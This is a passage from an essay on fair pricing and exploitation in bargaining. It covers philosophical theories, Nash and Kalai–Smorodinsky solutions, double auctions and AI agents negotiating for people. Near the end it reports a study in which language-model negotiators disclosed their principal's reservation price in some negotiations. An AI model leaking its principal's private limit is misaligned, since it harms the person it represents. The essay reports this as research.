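The wider dispute is about how far beyond a deal to look when judging its fairness. *Exploitation and Unjust Structures* (2025) criticises applied philosophers for often defining exploitation so narrowly that structural injustice becomes irrelevant. Wertheimer's test is open to that criticism. Steiner's is less open to it, but it requires facts that a negotiator seldom has, such as why the buyer needs a car and what he would have paid if nobody had wronged him.

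### Can a deal be worse than no deal?

None of these accounts can easily explain how selling the car for $5,900 could be morally worse than refusing to sell it. The seller has every right to keep the car, and if he does, the buyer gains nothing. If he sells, the buyer gains $100, the seller also benefits, both agree to the deal, and nobody else suffers.

Wertheimer and Zwolinski both discuss this as the *non-worseness claim*. Dealing with someone can't be worse than not dealing with them if:

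- one has a right not to deal with them at all;
- both sides benefit;
- both consent;
- the deal doesn't harm anybody else.

Zwolinski applies the claim to people who sell generators at very high prices after a natural disaster. We rarely blame people who stay at home and sell nothing, although they do even less for the victims. Barnes (2013) explains in *Exploitation as a Path to Development* that defenders of sweatshops rely on the same claim when they say a badly paid job is better for workers than no job.

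The claim is less persuasive in some rescues because they may not meet its first condition. If a man in a boat could easily save a drowning woman, many people think he has a duty to save her. If they are right, when he demands $100,000 he is threatening to withhold help he already owes her. But nobody has a duty to sell a used car, so the claim fully applies to the $5,900 sale.

Most philosophers who write about exploitation doubt the claim that exploiting people is no worse than neglecting them, according to the encyclopedia. Others accept it, and a post on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians suggests that perhaps neglect is worse than we thought. The post repeats the economist Joan Robinson's remark that being exploited by capitalists is nothing compared with the misery of not being exploited at all. This view is plausible for disaster victims but much less so for car buyers, since a seller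 who changes his mind and keeps his car hasn't neglected anyone.

*The Exploitation Problem* (Horton, 2019) sets out a dilemma. Many of us believe that exploiting people is wrong even when they consent to avoid suffering. This seems to imply that we should leave them to suffer rather than exploit them, which is hard to accept. But avoiding that conclusion seems to require very demanding duties to help.

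Horton discussed a similar puzzle in an earlier paper, *The All or Nothing Problem* (2017). A building is about to collapse on two children. You can save one or both, but either way you will lose your arms. It seems permissible to save neither, since the sacrifice is so great, and wrong to save only one, since saving the other would require no further sacrifice. Yet it would be absurd to conclude that saving neither is better than saving one. Horton answered that the permission to do nothing depends on being unwilling to make the sacrifice, so somebody who is willing to lose his arms should save both children.

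The same idea can apply to bargaining. A seller has the right to keep his car if he would rather have it than the money. But a seller who would take $4,000 is willing to part with it, so that right doesn't justify charging $5,900. He should sell at a fair price, but if he won't, it doesn't follow that he should refuse to sell at all.

However, saving the second child requires no extra sacrifice from the rescuer, whereas dropping the price from $5,900 to $5,000 costs the seller $900. Showing that he must give up that money requires a separate argument that he had no fair claim to it. The extension explains how an unfair deal could be wrong even when refusing would have been permissible, but it can't show which prices are unfair.

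Another possible answer is that the deal is wrong but others should allow it. *Wage Exploitation and the Nonworseness Claim* argues that we should sometimes allow wrongdoing to do more good. Wertheimer similarly treated how wrong exploitation is and whether anyone should intervene as separate questions. For example, banning the sale of water at $12 a bottle after a disaster could leave people with no water.

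But a ban doesn't always stop people from trading. Wertheimer noted that if a rescuer has no competitors and the law forbids him to charge an exorbitant price, he may offer a reasonable one. In the car sale, a cap of $5,200 would still leave the seller with a gain of $1,200, so he would sell, and the buyer would save $700. If the seller's limit were $5,500, the same cap would prevent a sale that could have benefited both. Somebody choosing a rule for many sales therefore has to compare the deals each rule would produce, but the non-worseness claim only compares one deal with no deal.

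Philosophers also disagree about how much consent matters. Benjamin Ferguson argues in *Exploitation's Grounding Problem* that people in many standard cases of exploitation give morally valid consent. If valid consent can make an otherwise wrong act permissible, those cases aren't wrong. Justice Everywhere's *What do we owe the victims of exploitation?* argues instead that the victims' claim to redress can't be dismissed just because they benefited and consented.

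Consent matters because it separates a sale from a theft. But a buyer who signs at $5,900 shows only that he prefers the deal to no deal. He can accept the terms and still think them unfair, as in the ultimatum game.

### What each view asks of a negotiator

These views lead to different instructions for anyone who bargains for somebody else, whether a person or an AI agent:

| View | What a negotiator must do | Is the honest $5,900 sale fair? |
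|---|---|---|
| Nozick | Use no force or fraud, and sell only what the principal rightfully owns | Yes |
| Rawls | Keep to fair rules of exchange, and leave the distribution of wealth to institutions | Yes, if those institutions are just; otherwise uncertain |
| Wertheimer | Charge no more than the competitive price | Yes, if similar cars would sell for $5,900 in a competitive market |
| Steiner | Avoid gaining from an earlier injustice to the counterpart | Yes, unless such an injustice raised the price |
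| Equal division | Split the surplus | No |

An agent that meets the four-part process standard does more than Nozick's theory requires, since Nozick forbids fraud but doesn't oblige sellers to volunteer every fact. To satisfy Wertheimer, the agent would also have to find out what similar cars cost and not charge an ignorant or hurried buyer more. It could rarely be sure that a deal would satisfy Steiner.

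Equal division is the only standard that makes the $5,900 sale unfair simply because it is lopsided. The encyclopedia notes that few current theories of exploitation use an egalitarian standard, because cases like the hiker's are so hard to explain with one. Wertheimer and Steiner instead object to honest deals because of the buyer's weak position or how he came to be in it. Their main disagreement with Nozick is over his view that an owner who may refuse to sell may generally also set any price he likes.

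How much to blame the seller is a separate question. In another paper, Ferguson argues that many ordinary deals are unfair to one side, but usually nobody can tell which. So he counts a deal as exploitation only if the person who makes the unfair gain believes, or ought to believe, that it wrongs the other party. If an agent sells the car for $5,900 without knowing the buyer's limit, it gives the seller no reason to think he got 95% of the surplus. If the agent has worked out from the buyer's messages that the buyer would pay $6,000, and tells the seller, the seller can no longer say he didn't know.

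## What division would be fair if both sides' limits were known?

Suppose the buyer and the seller of the car show each other their limits, $6,000 and $4,000. They still have to divide the $2,000 surplus. Telling their agents to cooperate wouldn't settle the split because, as *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) points out, what cooperation means is often unclear when there are many ways to share a surplus.

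Economists call this the *bargaining problem*. Let *g* be the buyer's gain in dollars, so the seller gains 2,000 − *g* and the price is 6,000 − *g*. The main rules for choosing *g* are:

- the *equal split*, which gives each side half of the money, so the price is (*s* + *b*) / 2;
- the *Nash solution*, which makes the product of the two sides' gains as large as possible;
- the *Kalai–Smorodinsky solution*, which gives both sides the same fraction of the most they could gain from a deal the other would accept, and makes that fraction as large as possible;
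- the *market price*, *m*, which is what comparable cars sell for, so *g* = *b* − *m*.

The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions measure gains in *utility*, meaning how much somebody values a deal compared with having no deal. If both sides value gains in plain dollars, these two rules agree with the equal split:

- Equal split: ($4,000 + $6,000) / 2 = $5,000.
- Nash: the product *g* × (2,000 − *g*) is 990,000 when *g* is $900 or $1,100, and it peaks at 1,000,000 when *g* is $1,000. The price is $5,000.
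- Kalai–Smorodinsky: either side could gain at most $2,000. Setting *g* / 2,000 equal to (2,000 − *g*) / 2,000 makes *g* $1,000, so the price is again $5,000.

Nash (1950) noted in *The Bargaining Problem* that his rule gives both sides the same profit when money is a good measure of what they value. Selling at the market price can divide the profit quite differently. If comparable cars sell for $5,600, the buyer gains $6,000 − $5,600 = $400 and the seller gains $1,600.

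### A cautious or poor buyer

Now suppose the buyer values a gain at the square root of its dollar amount. A gain of $400 is worth 20 to him and a gain of $1,600 is worth 40, so four times the money is worth only twice as much. He may be poor, so the first few hundred dollars matter most, or he may dislike risk. He would be as happy with a certain gain of $500 as with a coin toss between $2,000 and nothing, because √500 = ½ × √2,000. The seller still values every dollar equally.

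The Nash solution now maximises √*g* × (2,000 − *g*). Squaring this doesn't move the peak, so we can maximise *g* × (2,000 − *g*)² instead. Its slope is (2,000 − *g*) × (2,000 − 3*g*), which is zero at the peak, where *g* = 2,000 / 3, or about $667. The price is $5,333.

For Kalai–Smorodinsky, the buyer's fraction is √*g* / √2,000 and the seller's is (2,000 − *g*) / 2,000. If *x* is the buyer's fraction, then *g* = 2,000*x*², and the seller's fraction is 1 − *x*². Setting the two fractions equal gives *x* = 1 − *x*², so *x* = (√5 − 1) / 2, or about 0.618. The buyer's gain is therefore 2,000 × 0.618², or about $764, and the price is $5,236.

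The equal split and the market price don't change, since they count only money:

| Rule | Buyer's gain if he values plain dollars | Buyer's gain if he values square roots | Price in the square-root case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | $1,000 | $1,000 | $5,000 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | $1,000 | $764 | $5,236 |
| Nash | $1,000 | $667 | $5,333 |
| Market price | $400 | $400 | $5,600 |

"Fair division" can mean any of several rules, and under two of the most famous, this buyer pays more because he can't easily do without the deal. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, reports the general result that, under both rules, a bargainer does better when the other side becomes more averse to risk.

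At $5,000, raising the price by a dollar increases the seller's gain by 0.1% but reduces the value of the buyer's gain by only 0.05%, so the product of the two rises. It keeps rising until the price reaches $5,333. In an actual negotiation, holding out for a better price risks losing the deal, and the buyer fears that more than the seller does.

Rausser and Simon (2016), in *Nash bargaining and risk aversion*, show that this fear of ending up with nothing, or close to it, is what matters. A bargainer can be more cautious than another about nearly every gamble and still do better under both rules if he is more willing to risk the talks breaking down. Caution can also help a buyer when the purchase itself is risky, because he needs better terms before he will sign.

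### Choosing between Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky

Both rules satisfy three conditions, or *axioms*. They never choose a deal if another would make one side better off without hurting the other (*Pareto optimality*). They treat the two sides alike when their positions are alike (*symmetry*). Multiplying all of one side's utilities by the same number doesn't change the deal (*scale invariance*), so nobody has to compare the buyer's satisfaction with the seller's.

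The two rules differ only in their fourth axiom. Nash's is *independence of irrelevant alternatives*: if a deal is the right choice, it should still be the right choice after some of the other deals become unavailable. *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) replaced this with what is now called *individual monotonicity*: if more deals become possible and the most the other side could gain stays the same, a person shouldn't end up with less. Each rule is the only one that satisfies all four of its axioms.

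For example, suppose both sides value plain dollars and a new law caps the price of the car at $5,500. The Nash solution is still $5,000, since that price is still available. But the seller can now gain at most $1,500, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution sets the buyer's gain, *g*, so that *g* / 2,000 = (2,000 − *g*) / 1,500. The buyer's gain rises to $1,143 and the price falls to $4,857. Somebody who favours Nash would say the cap only removed prices the two sides weren't going to choose anyway, while somebody who favours Kalai–Smorodinsky would say the seller should settle for less because the most they could gain has fallen.

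Nash's rule looks worse when options are added. Suppose two people score deals from 0, for no deal, to 60, for their best possible deal. At first they can choose 60–0, 0–60 or 40–40, or draw lots between them, and both Nash's rule and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule choose 40–40. Then a 30–60 deal becomes possible. Nash's rule switches to it because the product of their scores rises from 40 × 40 = 1,600 to 30 × 60 = 1,800, so the first person loses 10 points because the pair gained an option. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule stays at 40–40, where each person gets two-thirds of their best possible score.

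Steinerberger (2026), in *A metric on solutions of the bargaining problem*, proved that the two rules are never further apart than in this example. He thinks Kalai–Smorodinsky gives no weight to the second person's advantage here, and Nash perhaps gives it too much. In the square-root car sale, the two rules differ by only $97.

Peitler (2024), in *Rational Bargaining*, rejects both rules. If two people want one item that they can't divide, an arbitrator following either rule would toss a coin. But under the standard theory of rational choice, nobody can strictly prefer a coin toss to both of its possible results. Peitler's rule instead picks the deal with the highest sum of the two sides' gains, each measured as a fraction of that side's best possible gain. The square-root buyer then gains only $500, at a price of $5,500. If both sides value plain dollars, the fractions add up to 1 at every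 price from $4,000 to $6,000, so the rule doesn't determine a price.

One argument for Nash's rule is that it removes differences in skill. Nash assumed that the two sides bargain equally well, so neither gains from having a better agent, the way Opus's clients seem to have in Project Deal. However, he was trying to work out what rational people would expect from a bargain. Kıbrıs distinguishes between using such a rule to predict an agreement and using it to recommend one. A good prediction should take into account the buyer's fear of losing the car, but it is much less clear that a fair price should depend on it.

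The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is attractive because both sides give up the same proportion of what they could have hoped for. Its weakness is that these hopes are unrealistic. The seller's best result is a price of $6,000, which would leave the buyer with no gain, and it isn't obvious why that price should affect what is fair.

### Need and taste

A square-root buyer who is poor might seem to deserve more than half of the surplus, not less. Yaari and Bar-Hillel (1984) tested such judgements in *On Dividing Justly* by asking people to divide 12 grapefruit and 12 avocados between two men, Jones and Smith. Jones's body gets 100 milligrams of a vitamin from each grapefruit and none from avocados, while Smith's gets 50 milligrams from each grapefruit or avocado. Both men value the fruit only for the vitamin.

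Of 163 people, 82% gave Jones 8 grapefruit and Smith everything else, so each man got 800 milligrams. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the same division. Only 2% chose the Nash solution, which, if both men get nothing without an agreement, gives Jones all the grapefruit (1,200 milligrams) and Smith all the avocados (600 milligrams).

In another version, which a different group answered, Smith got only 20 milligrams from each fruit. Yaari and Bar-Hillel also used the same numbers to describe tastes, as the most that each man would pay for a pound of fruit in cents. In every division shown here, Smith gets all the avocados:

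| Grapefruit for Jones and Smith | Need, Smith at 50 | Need, Smith at 20 | Taste, Smith at 50 | Taste, Smith at 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 and 0 (Nash) | 2% | 3% | 35% | 47% |
| 8 and 4 (Kalai–Smorodinsky) | 82% | 7% | 28% | 28% |
| 4 and 8 | Not offered | 82% | Not offered | 6% |

When Smith's need grew, most people gave him more fruit, so that both men got 400 milligrams. Neither the Nash rule nor the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule does this. Going from 50 to 20 multiplies all of Smith's utilities by 0.4, and both rules ignore such changes because they satisfy scale invariance, the axiom that makes it unnecessary to compare two people's welfare.

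People's sympathy had limits. When Smith could get only 9.1 milligrams from each fruit, he needed 10 of the 12 grapefruit for an equal vitamin intake, and only 38% of 52 people chose to give him that many. People also had much less sympathy for weak tastes than for poor health, even though the numbers were identical. By analogy, whether the cautious car buyer deserves a better price could depend on whether he is poor or merely nervous, and we can't tell which from his square-root formula.

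Dividing the fruit is only partly comparable to a sale, because nobody owned the fruit beforehand, while the seller owns the car. He may reasonably ask why he should accept a lower price because the buyer is poor. Rawls would leave the relief of poverty to taxes and other institutions.

A rule that accounted for need would also have to compare the two people. Kıbrıs describes an *egalitarian* rule that gives both sides the same gain in utility. If we measure money in hundreds of dollars, the square-root buyer gets 16 units, or $1,600, because √16 = 4 and the seller also gets 4. If we measure it in thousands, he gets 1 unit, or $1,000, because √1 = 1 and the seller also gets 1. Somebody has to decide how much the buyer's satisfaction counts compared with the seller's, and that decision determines the price.

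### Contribution and the market

Sharing in proportion to contribution, one of the principles Welsh lists, is usually called *equity*. *Judgments of Distributive Justice* quotes the sociologist George Homans's rule that two people's rewards should be in the same ratio as their standing on whatever measure is relevant. Suppose that measure is the work they put into the sale. If the seller spent six hours cleaning and advertising the car and the buyer spent two hours travelling to see it, the seller should get three-quarters of the surplus, or $1,500, making the price $5,500.

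Dividing the surplus in proportion to each side's contribution rewards effort, which the other rules ignore. But the ratio depends on what counts as a contribution, such as the seller's new tyres or the buyer's years of saving, and each side can choose the measure that favours it. Arguably, both contribute equally, since the whole surplus disappears if either of them leaves, and this is probably the best argument for an equal split.

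The market price avoids arguments about effort, and Wertheimer defended it as the price that neither side's ignorance or desperation could distort. The car buyer's and seller's limits can differ from a market price of $5,600 because they can include the trouble of dealing with somebody else. Finding another car might cost the buyer $400 in time and travel, so he would pay up to $6,000 for this one. The seller might need money this week and have only a dealer's offer of $4,000.

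If the seller had time to find another buyer, also at a cost of $400, his limit would be $5,200. An equal split would then give ($5,200 + $6,000) / 2 = $5,600, the same as the market price. Being in a hurry therefore costs him $600 under an equal split and nothing under the market rule. An equal split keeps a buyer from paying more because he is cautious, but it doesn't protect someone with poor alternatives.

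The market rule has its own problems. Hardship can affect the market price itself, as in a famine, and some goods have no market. The rule can also block useful deals. If comparable cars sold for $6,500, this buyer would refuse to pay that much, and the rule would prevent a sale at $5,000 even though he and a hurried seller would both gain from it.

### What each rule needs to know

Knowing both limits is enough for only one of these rules:

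| Rule | Facts needed besides the two limits |
|---|---|
| Equal split | None |
| Nash | How strongly each side values every possible gain |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | The same, and any caps or other terms that restrict the most each side could gain |
| Market price | Recent prices of cars of similar age, mileage and condition |
| Contribution | What each side put in, and how to compare it |
| Need | Each side's circumstances, and how to compare their welfare |

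The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions depend on each side's attitude to risk as well as which prices it prefers. Zhang and Zhang (2014), in *An Ordinal Bargaining Solution with Fixed-Point Property*, explain that preference rankings leave out attitudes to risk. The plain-dollar buyer and the square-root buyer, for example, both prefer $4,500 to $5,000, and $5,000 to $5,500. To tell them apart, an agent would have to learn which gambles the buyer would accept, for instance by finding out whether he would take a certain $500 over the coin toss.

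The buyer has a reason to lie, because appearing less cautious gets him a better price. Kıbrıs reports that when two people divide a single good under the Nash rule, each does best by claiming to be as tolerant of risk as possible, and they end up splitting it equally. In that case, collecting the extra information would only bring them back to $5,000.

The equal split needs the fewest facts, but it accepts both limits however they arose. If the buyer's limit had risen from $5,000 to $6,000 because his old car was stolen, the midpoint would have risen by $500, and Steiner would say the seller exploited him. Yaari and Bar-Hillel quote Rawls's complaint that bargaining theories lack a morally acceptable starting point. It also applies to the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions, because they too measure each side's gain from what it would have without a deal.

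## Can a fair division be specified when the other side's limit is private?

Splitting the surplus evenly requires knowing both limits, but in a real sale each side knows only its own. The seller's agent could ask the buyer for his limit and promise him a price halfway between that and the seller's secret limit of $4,000. If the buyer's true limit is $6,000 and he reports it, he pays $5,000. If he reports $4,400 instead, he pays ($4,000 + $4,400) / 2 = $4,200 and keeps $1,800 of the $2,000 surplus.

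Each dollar the buyer takes off his reported limit saves him 50 cents, as long as the report stays above the seller's limit. If he reports $3,900, there is no deal and he loses the $1,000 he would have gained by being honest. The seller is similarly tempted to report too high a limit. If the seller reports $5,600 and the buyer $4,400, there is no reported surplus to divide, and neither gains anything.

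### Sealed offers

In *Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (1983), the economists Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson worked out how far rational bargainers would exaggerate. In their game, now called a *double auction*, each side submits a sealed offer. If the buyer's offer is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the price halfway between the two. Otherwise they don't trade and can't try again.

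The standard example puts both limits on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely and neither limit depending on the other. Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere (2000), in *Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, give the offers in the most efficient equilibrium, where neither side could do better by changing its strategy alone:

- a seller with limit *s* asks for 2*s*/3 + 1/4;
- a buyer with limit *b* offers 2*b*/3 + 1/12.

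The buyer's formula comes from weighing two effects of raising his offer *x* slightly. He gains *b* − *x* on each extra trade this wins him, but pays half of the increase on every trade he would have made anyway. The seller's asking price is equally likely to be anywhere from 1/4 to 11/12, and the buyer already trades when it is between 1/4 and *x*, a range of *x* − 1/4. The effects balance when *b* − *x* = (*x* − 1/4) / 2, which gives *x* = 2*b*/3 + 1/12.

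The two offers meet only if 2*b*/3 + 1/12 ≥ 2*s*/3 + 1/4, which simplifies to *b* − *s* ≥ 1/4, so pairs with a smaller surplus don't trade. If the car buyer and seller know only that the other's limit is equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $10,000, the buyer offers $4,833, the seller asks for $5,167, and they lose the whole $2,000 surplus. If the range is instead $3,000 to $7,000, the buyer offers $5,333, the seller asks for $4,667, and they trade at $5,000.

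A gap of size *g* has a probability density of 1 − *g*, so the possible gains in the double auction average ∫*g*(1 − *g*)d*g* from 0 to 1, or 1/6 per pair. Counting only gaps of at least 1/4 gives 9/64, so the traders realise 27/32, or about 84%, of the possible gains. The 7/16 of worthwhile trades that they miss are the least valuable ones.

The result also depends on both sides giving up when the offers don't meet. After offers of $4,833 and $5,167, each side could work out the other's limit from the formulas and see that a deal was possible. Ausubel and colleagues point out that the rule requires both sides to commit to walking away from gains they know exist. If the two sides expected a second chance, they would bid differently the first time. A seller could program an agent to walk away, but would have a reason to restart it once the offers failed to meet.

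### Why no rule completes every good trade

In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that a cleverer rule can't recover all the lost gains. Under their conditions, no rule can do all of these things:

- complete every worthwhile trade;
- make honest reporting each side's best strategy;
- leave nobody expecting to lose by taking part;
- work without money from outside.

The theorem assumes that the two limits are independent, that each could lie anywhere in a continuous range, and that each side values every extra dollar equally. The ranges must also overlap, so that trade might or might not be worthwhile. The theorem covers ordinary haggling as well as sealed reports, because a rule under which people report their limits honestly can reproduce any equilibrium of a bargaining game.

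Getting both sides to report their limits honestly requires money from outside the deal. One way is to have the buyer pay the seller's reported limit and the seller receive the buyer's. In the car sale, the buyer pays $4,000 and the seller gets $6,000. Each gains the full $2,000 and neither can do better by lying, but someone else has to supply the missing $2,000. If limits range from $0 to $10,000, this subsidy averages $1,667 per pair.

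If the organiser charged entry fees to recover the money, a buyer whose limit is $0 would refuse to pay because he expects no gain. Charging more to buyers who report higher limits would again give them a reason to lie. Ausubel and colleagues show that any other efficient and honest rule gives people the same expected gains as this one, apart from fixed fees, so it has the same problem.

The proof doesn't require the division to be fair. Some worthwhile trades fail even if nobody cares how the gains are divided, so no rule can always find the true surplus and split it equally. In the example with limits from 0 to 1, no rule can do better than the double auction's 84%.

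One exception is when everyone knows that the seller's limit is below $4,500 and the buyer's is above $5,500, because a fixed price of $5,000 then always works. The grocery trades that Miceli-Barone and colleagues gave to language models were of this easy kind, since the buyer's limit was always above the seller's. When neither side knew the other's limit, all five models reached a deal in at least 97.5% of trials. Pairs running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 split the surplus almost equally, while sellers running on GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5-9B took 56% and 60% of it. These results don't show how the models would do when a deal might be impossible.

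Real bargainers do worse than the theorem requires. In *The Efficiency of Real-World Bargaining*, Larsen (2014) studied negotiations at wholesale used-car auctions. He estimated that 17–24% of negotiating pairs failed to trade although both could have gained, which wasted 12–23% of the available gains. The best possible rule would have come close to full efficiency, so private limits don't explain all of the loss.

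Hidden facts about the car can prevent more trades than hidden limits. Suppose only the seller knows a car's quality, sellers' limits are equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $10,000, and a buyer would value any car at 1.5 times its seller's limit. If he offers $6,000, only sellers with limits up to $6,000 accept. Their limits average $3,000, so he can expect a car worth $4,500 to him. He would expect to lose a quarter of his money at any other price too, so he buys nothing, even though every trade could have benefited both sides. Ausubel and colleagues report that no other rule can produce any trade here. An agent that discloses the car's faults, as the process standard requires, avoids this problem, but the two sides still have to bargain without knowing each other's limits.

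### The same rule with different estimates

An agent that can't rely on reports could estimate the buyer's limit instead. Suppose the seller's agent estimates it at $7,000 and sincerely proposes ($4,000 + $7,000) / 2 = $5,500 as the fair price. If the buyer's limit is really $5,400, he walks away, and he and the seller lose a surplus of $1,400. He may also think the agent was greedy.

Xie (2026), in *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents*, models this failure when both sides use agents. The good costs the seller nothing, so its whole value to the buyer is surplus, but neither agent knows that value exactly. The seller's agent has an estimate *m*ₛ and has promised to leave the buyer a share *η* of it, so it charges (1 − *η*)*m*ₛ. The buyer's agent has its own estimate *m*ʙ and must secure a share *σ*, so it pays at most (1 − *σ*)*m*ʙ. They trade only if

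(1 − *η*)*m*ₛ ≤ (1 − *σ*)*m*ʙ.

If both principals choose the same share, trade fails whenever the seller's estimate of what the item is worth to the buyer is higher than the buyer's own. For example, both might want the buyer to get half. A seller's agent that thinks a software licence is worth $120 to the buyer asks for $60, but a buyer's agent that thinks it is worth $100 will pay only $50.

Xie then considers two kinds of evidence the seller could offer to rescue such a deal. *Signal evidence* shows what information the seller's agent received about the good's value, and a good signal can justify a high price. *Execution evidence* shows that the agent applied the rule it had promised to follow. If that rule is restrained, this evidence assures the buyer that the agent isn't secretly overcharging him.

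The difference matters in a case built from numbers in Xie's illustrations. A good is equally likely to be worth $1,000 or $3,000. Each agent gets a signal of its value, and the seller's is right 78% of the time and the buyer's 72%. The seller's agent gets a high signal and estimates $2,560, while the buyer's agent gets a low one and estimates $1,560. If both rules leave the buyer 20% of the estimated value, the seller's agent asks for $2,048 and the buyer's agent will pay at most $1,248.

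Execution evidence would confirm that $2,048 follows from the rule, but the buyer's agent still wouldn't pay it. Signal evidence would raise the agent's estimate to $2,160 and its maximum to $1,728, which is still too low. To trade in this case, both sides have to share what they know. If the seller's agent also learns the buyer's signal and lowers its own estimate to $2,160, they can trade at $1,728.

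Xie values proof only for its effects. Signal evidence that only persuades buyers to accept higher prices can be worth more to the seller than to society. Execution evidence can help both sides, because a buyer who can't see how the seller sets prices protects himself with a stricter rule. In one constructed example, the buyer demands 25% of the estimated value when the seller's restraint is unproven, but only 5% when the seller can prove it. The paper is purely theoretical, so it doesn't show how often real agents would fail to trade for these reasons.

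### Substitutes for the true surplus

People seem to hold each other to fair divisions less when they don't know how much there is to divide. In *Fairness has less impact when agents are less informed* (Huang, Kessler and Niederle, 2024), buyers made offers that sellers could accept or refuse, and the experiment varied whether each knew what the good was worth to the other. Counting refused offers as zero, the buyer's and seller's shares of the surplus differed by an average of about 10 percentage points when both knew and about 25 when neither did. Without this information, buyers made more selfish offers and sellers were more willing to accept them.

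Bargainers who can't see each other's limits often split the difference between their offers. Keniston, Larsen and colleagues (2024), in *Splitting the Difference in Incomplete-Information Bargaining*, studied bargaining over used cars, insurance claims, houses, tariffs, eBay listings and rickshaw fares, and on a television game show. In every setting, people favoured offers halfway between the last two, and such offers were more likely to be accepted. An earlier version, *Fairness in Incomplete Information Bargaining* (2021), argues that people may treat the last two offers as the bounds of the surplus, which would make the midpoint look fair.

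A seller's agent that knows people like to split the difference can profit by opening high. If the buyer has offered $4,600 and the agent asks for $5,400, the midpoint is $5,000. If the agent asks for $6,600 instead, the midpoint is $5,600, though neither side's limit has changed.

Xie argues that a seller can't prove it has left the buyer a given share of the true surplus, because nobody can observe the buyer's true value. A promise that others can check has to refer to something else, such as a list price, a public benchmark, or a rule that applies to a whole class of buyers.

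#### A public benchmark

Neither side can change a market price by lying about its limit, so basing the sale on that price removes the incentive to lie. However, it also rules out some trades that would benefit both sides. If each side's limit is equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $10,000, both would accept a fixed price of $5,000 in only a quarter of pairs. Those pairs gain $5,000 on average, so the fixed price achieves 75% of the possible gains, compared with 84% for the double auction.

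A benchmark price is less reliable when the item has few buyers and sellers. Ausubel and colleagues report that with *m* buyers and *m* sellers in a market, the lost gains from trade shrink roughly in proportion to 1/*m*², so doubling the number of traders cuts the loss to about a quarter. A rare car doesn't have a market with many traders. The seller's agent can also choose comparisons that support a higher price, such as advertised prices instead of completed sales, or cars with lower mileage. To prevent this, the two sides would have to agree on the source before either looked up the price.

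#### Fairness before anyone knows the values

A rule can also aim to be fair on average across all possible buyers. In *On the Efficiency of Fair and Truthful Trade Mechanisms*, Babaioff, Feng and Manaker Morag (2025) show that the obvious version, which gives both sides equal expected gains, can prevent most of the trade.

In their example, the good costs the seller nothing, and the chance that a buyer would pay at least *p* dollars is 1/*p*, for prices from $1 up to some maximum. Any price in that range earns the seller $1 on average, and no honest rule earns more. If both sides must have equal expected gains, they can therefore gain at most $2 in total. With a maximum of $1 million, the possible gains average 1 + ln(1,000,000), or about $14.82, so requiring equal expected gains loses more than 86% of them.

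One proposed alternative is an average version of the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, which gives both sides the same fraction of the most they could expect. Suppose a digital good costs nothing to copy and buyers' values are spread evenly from $0 to $100. The seller would do best at a price of $50, gaining $25 on average, and buyers would do best at $0, gaining $50 on average. At $20, the seller gains 0.8 × $20 = $16 on average and buyers gain 0.8 × $40 = $32, so each side gets 64% of its ideal and together they realise 96% of the possible gains. Even in less favourable cases, some rule of this kind always achieves at least half of what could be achieved without the fairness requirement by a rule that gives neither side a reason to lie, and no higher guarantee is possible.

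Individual buyers can still get very different shares. One who values the good at $21 keeps $1, and one who values it at $100 keeps $80. The method also assumes everybody agrees on the spread of values. A seller who persuades a regulator that values run up to $200 gets a price of $40. If the agent learns who the buyer is and adjusts the price, the average no longer describes that buyer's deal.

Since requiring fairness can prevent trades, the designer of such a rule needs a way to weigh fairness against trade. *Repeated Bilateral Trade* (2026) multiplies the total gain by a score for how fairly it is divided, which falls to zero if one side takes everything. One measure of this kind is the square root of the product of the two gains. It gives the car sale a value of 1,000 at $5,000, about 436 at $5,900, and zero if there is no sale, so even a very lopsided deal ranks above no deal. But a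 designer who doesn't know the limits can only estimate these values.

#### A trusted third party

If both sides are afraid to reveal their limits to each other, they could send sealed reports to a mediator, but they would still have a reason to misreport. A mediator that splits the reported surplus is running a double auction, and the buyer still gains by reporting $4,400. To get the best available result, the mediator has to turn away some pairs who could have traded, and both sides have to believe that it will stick to those refusals and keep their reports secret.

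*NDAI Agreements* (2025) proposes secure hardware for this role, for an inventor who fears that a buyer will steal an idea after seeing it. Each side's agent runs inside a protected part of a computer, where the seller's agent reveals the invention's value and the two bargain. The system releases the invention and the payment only if both accept, and otherwise deletes the session. This protects against theft, but a buyer can still give his own agent a false limit, and nobody can examine a person's limit the way a buyer's agent could examine an invention inside the hardware.

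A third party could do more by subsidizing trades, since the theorem rules out full efficiency only without a subsidy. A marketplace might pay part of the subsidy to attract traders, but buyers and sellers could then invent trades to collect the money.

#### A cap on the agent's estimated share

Finally, the seller's agent could promise to take no more than 60% of its estimate of the surplus. If it correctly estimates the buyer's limit at $6,000, it may charge up to $5,200. If it mistakenly estimates the limit at $7,000, it may charge up to $4,000 + 0.6 × $3,000 = $5,800, which would give the seller 90% of the real surplus.

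The cap is therefore looser for an agent that overestimates. A seller who resents the cap could choose an estimator that overestimates, and would lose only the sales to buyers who walk away. Execution evidence could show that the agent kept within 60% of its estimate, but not that the estimate was reasonable. An agent can stay within the cap on every sale and still take nearly everything from some buyers. Following the cap also requires the agent to work out how much each buyer would pay.

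### How well agents can infer a limit

Sometimes an agent doesn't have to infer the other side's limit, because the other side discloses it. In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) tested 17 open-weight models bargaining on behalf of a simulated person. They disclosed that person's limit in 2–80% of negotiations, depending on the model. To measure the effect, Liu added a sentence disclosing the limit to the messages of a simple rule-based agent. The agent's share of the best surplus it could have obtained fell from 70% to zero, because the scripted counterpart offered exactly the limit and refused to move, which a real counterpart might not do.

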